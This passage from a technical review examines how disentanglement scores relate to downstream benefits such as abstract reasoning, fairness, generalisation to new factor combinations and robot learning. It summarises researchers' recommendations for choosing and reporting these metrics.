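Separation should matter more for a task that requires comparing factors across several images. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) describes such a task, based on an intelligence test called Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The model must choose the missing picture from six candidates by working out how the pictures are related, for instance that the wall colour stays the same along each row.

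In one study, researchers trained 3,600 reasoning models on codes from 360 encoders. Models with more disentangled codes performed better, and in particular learned faster from fewer samples. Locatello and colleagues later noted that this benefit is specific to some notions of disentanglement, such as those behind DCI-D and the FactorVAE score. A high score on a metric based on another notion therefore doesn't guarantee the same benefit.

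*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeats the experiment on Shapes3D with Ada-GVAE, a VAE trained on pairs of related images. When the reasoning models had few samples, those whose encoders had a lower reconstruction loss did much better. With many samples, the advantage disappeared, as it had in the original study. The reconstruction loss requires no factor labels, so it could help choose an encoder when no disentanglement score is available. But a low loss also means the code keeps more information about the image, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of separation either.

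### Fairness

Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) asked in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* whether disentangled codes lead to fairer predictions. The task is to predict a target factor without letting an unrecorded sensitive factor influence the prediction.

*Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) sets out the procedure. The researchers used 12,600 trained encoders and took every pair of factors in turn as target and sensitive factor. On dSprites, with five factors, that makes 20 prediction tasks per encoder. They trained boosted trees on 10,000 labelled examples for each task and computed

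unfairness = (1/|S|) Σₛ TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s)).

Here ŷ is the prediction, and s runs over the |S| values of the sensitive factor. TV is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no prediction is the difference in the probability of "yes". An encoder's unfairness is the average over its tasks.

Unfairness can arise even when the target and the sensitive factor are independent. Suppose each is a separate coin flip, 0 or 1, and the code stores only their sum. The target must be 0 if the sum is 0 and 1 if the sum is 2, but it could be either if the sum is 1. A classifier that predicts 1 when the sum is 1 is right 75 per cent of the time, and no classifier can do better. It predicts 1 half of the time when the sensitive factor is 0, always when the sensitive factor is 1, and three quarters of the time overall. Both rates differ from the overall rate by 0.25, so the unfairness is 0.25. It would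 be 0 if the code stored the two flips in separate dimensions.

Locatello and colleagues found that several disentanglement scores consistently correlated with greater fairness across the trained encoders. This is probably the most direct benefit in the early studies, because the sensitive factor can do less harm if it is stored in different dimensions from the target. But a classifier that perfectly predicts a target independent of the sensitive factor has an unfairness of 0, however the code stores the factors, so at least part of the correlation could arise because some codes preserve more information.

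### New combinations of familiar factors

An encoder that has separated shape from size should recognise a small square even if it has seen only large squares and small hearts. Mahon and colleagues tested this by removing every image with one combination of shape and size and training the encoder on the rest. They then trained a neural network to predict the factors from the codes and tested it on the missing combination. They repeated this for five combinations on dSprites, eight on Shapes3D and six on MPI3D, and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

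These are the results for the β-VAE, in per cent. The columns marked "random" show the accuracy when the test images were a random selection instead of a new combination.

| Data set | Shape, new combination | Shape, random | Size, new combination | Size, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0 | 82 | 62 | 66 |
| Shapes3D | 33 | 96 | 68 | 97 |
| MPI3D | 89 | 91 | 4 | 77 |

On dSprites and MPI3D, the network still predicted one of the two factors but could barely predict the other. Supervision did not solve the problem. MTD, which was trained with factor labels, predicted both factors perfectly on random test images from Shapes3D, but its scores fell to 0 for shape and 0.5 for size on new combinations.

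Mahon and colleagues then correlated each disentanglement score with accuracy on new combinations:

| Score | Shapes3D only | All three data sets |
|---|---|---|
| SNC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| DCI-C | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| MIG | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| MED | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Informativeness | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| SAP | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| NK | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| IRS | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| DCI-D | 0.47 | 0.46 |

All the correlations are positive, whereas Montero and colleagues reported in 2020 that disentanglement was unrelated to success on new combinations. Mahon and colleagues object that the earlier test measured errors in the decoder's images, so a poor decoder could have led to a bad result even when the code was good. Mahon and colleagues also tested more models and scores.

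Their own score, SNC, came first, but it has an advantage because it measures how accurately single dimensions predict shape and size, the same two factors the network must predict in the task. The correlations across all three data sets are also hard to interpret, because the networks rarely got both factors right on dSprites or MPI3D. These correlations therefore partly reflect whether a score happens to be higher on Shapes3D than on the other two. The Shapes3D column avoids this problem but covers only one data set and six kinds of model.

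Some of the accuracy figures are also inconsistent. For a semi-supervised model on Shapes3D, Mahon and colleagues report 0 per cent accuracy for shape but 30 per cent for shape and size together. Accuracy on both together cannot exceed accuracy on shape alone, and the correction for guessing is too small to explain the difference. The ranking of the scores is therefore suggestive at best.

### A robotics test from 2026

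*GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests disentanglement on a practical task. It studies latent action models, which encode what changed between two consecutive video frames. These codes let a robot learn from videos that have no accompanying movement data. Earlier models put every change into one block of numbers, while GDLAM divides the code into four groups and penalises overlap between them.

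In one experiment, the video-prediction model stayed fixed and only the latent action model that supplied its codes changed. The last column gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the predicted videos against the real ones, averaged over three test sets. Higher values mean a closer match.

| Latent action model | Modularity score | MIG | DCI-D | Video match, dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 19.46 |
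| MVP-LAM | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 19.60 |
| GDLAM | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 19.85 |

The ranking is the same in every column, but although GDLAM has a large lead on the scores, its predicted videos are only slightly better. The gain was larger in robot control. On the SIMPLER set of simulated tasks, robots trained with GDLAM codes succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time, 9.4 percentage points more than with MVP-LAM.

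These results fit the claim that disentanglement helps, but they leave the same doubt as the 2020 study. By three different estimates, GDLAM's code also contained more information about the robot's actions than any competing code, which could explain the results instead. Yang and colleagues came close to distinguishing the two explanations when they removed the penalty on overlap. DCI-D fell from 0.88 to 0.61, while the information about actions fell only from 1.22 to 1.14 bits. If robots trained with that version also did much worse at their tasks, separation would be the likely cause, but the table of these results does not include task success.

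Wybitul and colleagues' 2026 study of forgetting in language models cannot fill this gap, because it uses a different notion of disentanglement.

### What researchers recommend

Eastwood and Williams recommend reporting disentanglement, completeness and informativeness separately. Carbonneau and colleagues agree, because codes with very different faults can get the same combined score. They would also report each factor's score separately. Four factors scoring 0.9 and one scoring 0 average the same as five factors scoring 0.72, but the first result points to a problem with one factor and the second to a weak model.

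They also advise computing each score several times on the same code and reporting the mean and standard deviation. Even with 10,000 samples, they found that DCI with random forests and the FactorVAE score could be off by about 0.03, so a difference of 0.02 between two models means little. These repeats measure only the noise in the score, so comparing training methods also requires training models with several random seeds.

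Carbonneau and colleagues mainly advise choosing the score by application. If people will control a model by moving one value up or down, the relation between that value and the factor should at least be monotonic, meaning that it never changes direction. If the factors are categories, the score should not assume that they have an order. For most applications, they consider modularity more important than compactness. A speaker's identity, for example, includes pitch, speech rate and many features that even experts cannot list, so it needs several dimensions, and it matters more whether those dimensions also encode anything else.

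Of the scores they tested, Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI aggregation, applied to the importances from boosted trees or to mutual information, and ideally to both. This aggregation measures modularity, unlike those of MIG and SAP, and using both estimators guards against the bias of either one.

Joshi and colleagues choose a score based on what a method is claimed to guarantee. If it should recover the factors up to order and scale, MCC with ordinary correlation fits. If each factor may also pass through a curved but always rising function, MCC with rank correlation fits better. If any invertible linear mixture of the factors is allowed, R² is enough. They also want every score compared with a baseline from a random or constant code. For MCC, they set a limit of about 0.1 dimensions per sample, so 500 labelled images support a code of at most about 50 dimensions.

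### Where the advice conflicts

The recommendations differ most when factors are correlated. Joshi and colleagues prefer R² in this case, but R² does not measure whether each factor has its own dimension. On a synthetic benchmark, researchers can avoid this conflict by training the encoder on correlated data and scoring it on images with independent factors. The test images will include combinations of factors that were rare in training, so a low score may reflect poor generalisation as well as mixing of factors within dimensions.

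Researchers also disagree about how to score codes that have more dimensions than there are labelled factors. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend such codes, because the extra dimensions leave room for complex and unlabelled factors, and they favour DCI with random forests. Joshi and colleagues find no single score reliable for these codes. They suggest computing several scores and comparing the results with those for codes that have as many dimensions as factors.

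Researchers also disagree about estimators. Carbonneau and colleagues are wary of scores that sort values into bins, as mutual information estimates usually do, while Locatello and colleagues would use mutual information alongside boosted trees. Reporting the results from both estimators is a reasonable compromise, since a large difference between them is a reason for caution.

Mahon and colleagues' test on Shapes3D also weakens the case for prioritising modularity over compactness. The compactness scores DCI-C and MIG predicted success on new combinations of factors much better than the modularity score DCI-D did. Mahon and colleagues suggest that DCI-D, like their own metric NK, penalises a code for holding extra, entangled copies of a factor. Such copies matter to someone who wants to interpret single dimensions, but they need not harm a classifier that can use the clean copy. This supports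 choosing a score for each application instead of using one default for all of them.

Together, the recommendations and the evidence suggest these choices:

| Purpose | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret or adjust single dimensions | DCI-D from two estimators | Informativeness, results for each factor and a random code |
| Show recovery up to order and scale | MCC on independent factors with a short code | A random code of the same size |
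| Show recovery up to a linear mixture | R² on new data | The factors that the regression fails to predict |
| Perform a known task | Performance on that task | DCI-D and informativeness, to help explain failures |

The last row follows from the weakness of the evidence that any score predicts performance. But measuring performance directly can take a lot of computation. To test new combinations, for example, Mahon and colleagues had to train several hundred VAEs, because each missing combination requires a new encoder. A score that reliably predicted the outcome would make most of that training unnecessary.

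### Current practice

Yang and colleagues follow some of this advice by reporting the Modularity score, MIG and DCI-D together and measuring separately how much information the code contains. All three scores rank their six models in the same order, which seems to confirm that ranking strongly.

However, the way they compute the Modularity score favours GDLAM. They pool the information within each group of dimensions before scoring, and they treat every competing code as one large group. Suppose a competing code had seven dimensions, each an equally informative copy of a different one of the seven action factors. Its ordinary Modularity score would be 1, but its pooled score would be 0, because the group is equally informative about all seven factors. Part of GDLAM's lead on this score may therefore come from the grouping.

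GDLAM's code also has 128 dimensions for seven factors, and Joshi and colleagues would ask for a random baseline in that case. The table of scores doesn't include one, although Yang and colleagues ran a similar check on their information estimates by shuffling codes and actions. The three scores use recorded robot actions as the true factors, so Yang and colleagues' term for them, "label-free", applies only to training.

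*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* compares six methods on six data sets of video, audio and time series, using up to ten scores. Its summary table averages all the scores that apply to a data set, which goes against the advice to keep properties separate. A second table ranks the methods on each score, and the rankings differ in ways the average doesn't show. One of the scores, M-Swap, exchanges the dimensions for one factor between two sequences, decodes the results and checks that only that factor changed. A method called SKD ranks second on M-Swap but last on the modularity score DCI-M, and a β-VAE has the opposite ranks. However, the differences on M-Swap are small, with SKD at 0.69 and the β-VAE at 0.66.

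The same benchmark offers a way to score models without human labels. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, assigns a value to every factor in each video. The researchers used these values to rank the methods by the average of M-Swap and the three DCI scores on Shapes3D and on Sprites, a set of animated characters. The rankings were almost the same as with the true labels.

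This is encouraging, but both data sets are synthetic and have clearly visible factors, and averaging four scores can hide errors in any one of them. On 100 samples from real videos of people talking, the model's labels matched human labels every time for sex and 92 per cent of the time for background, but only 63 per cent of the time for shirt colour. The researchers could not usefully repeat the ranking test on these videos, because even their best method failed to separate the factors. A vision-language model can make labels much cheaper, but researchers still have to decide which property to measure with them.
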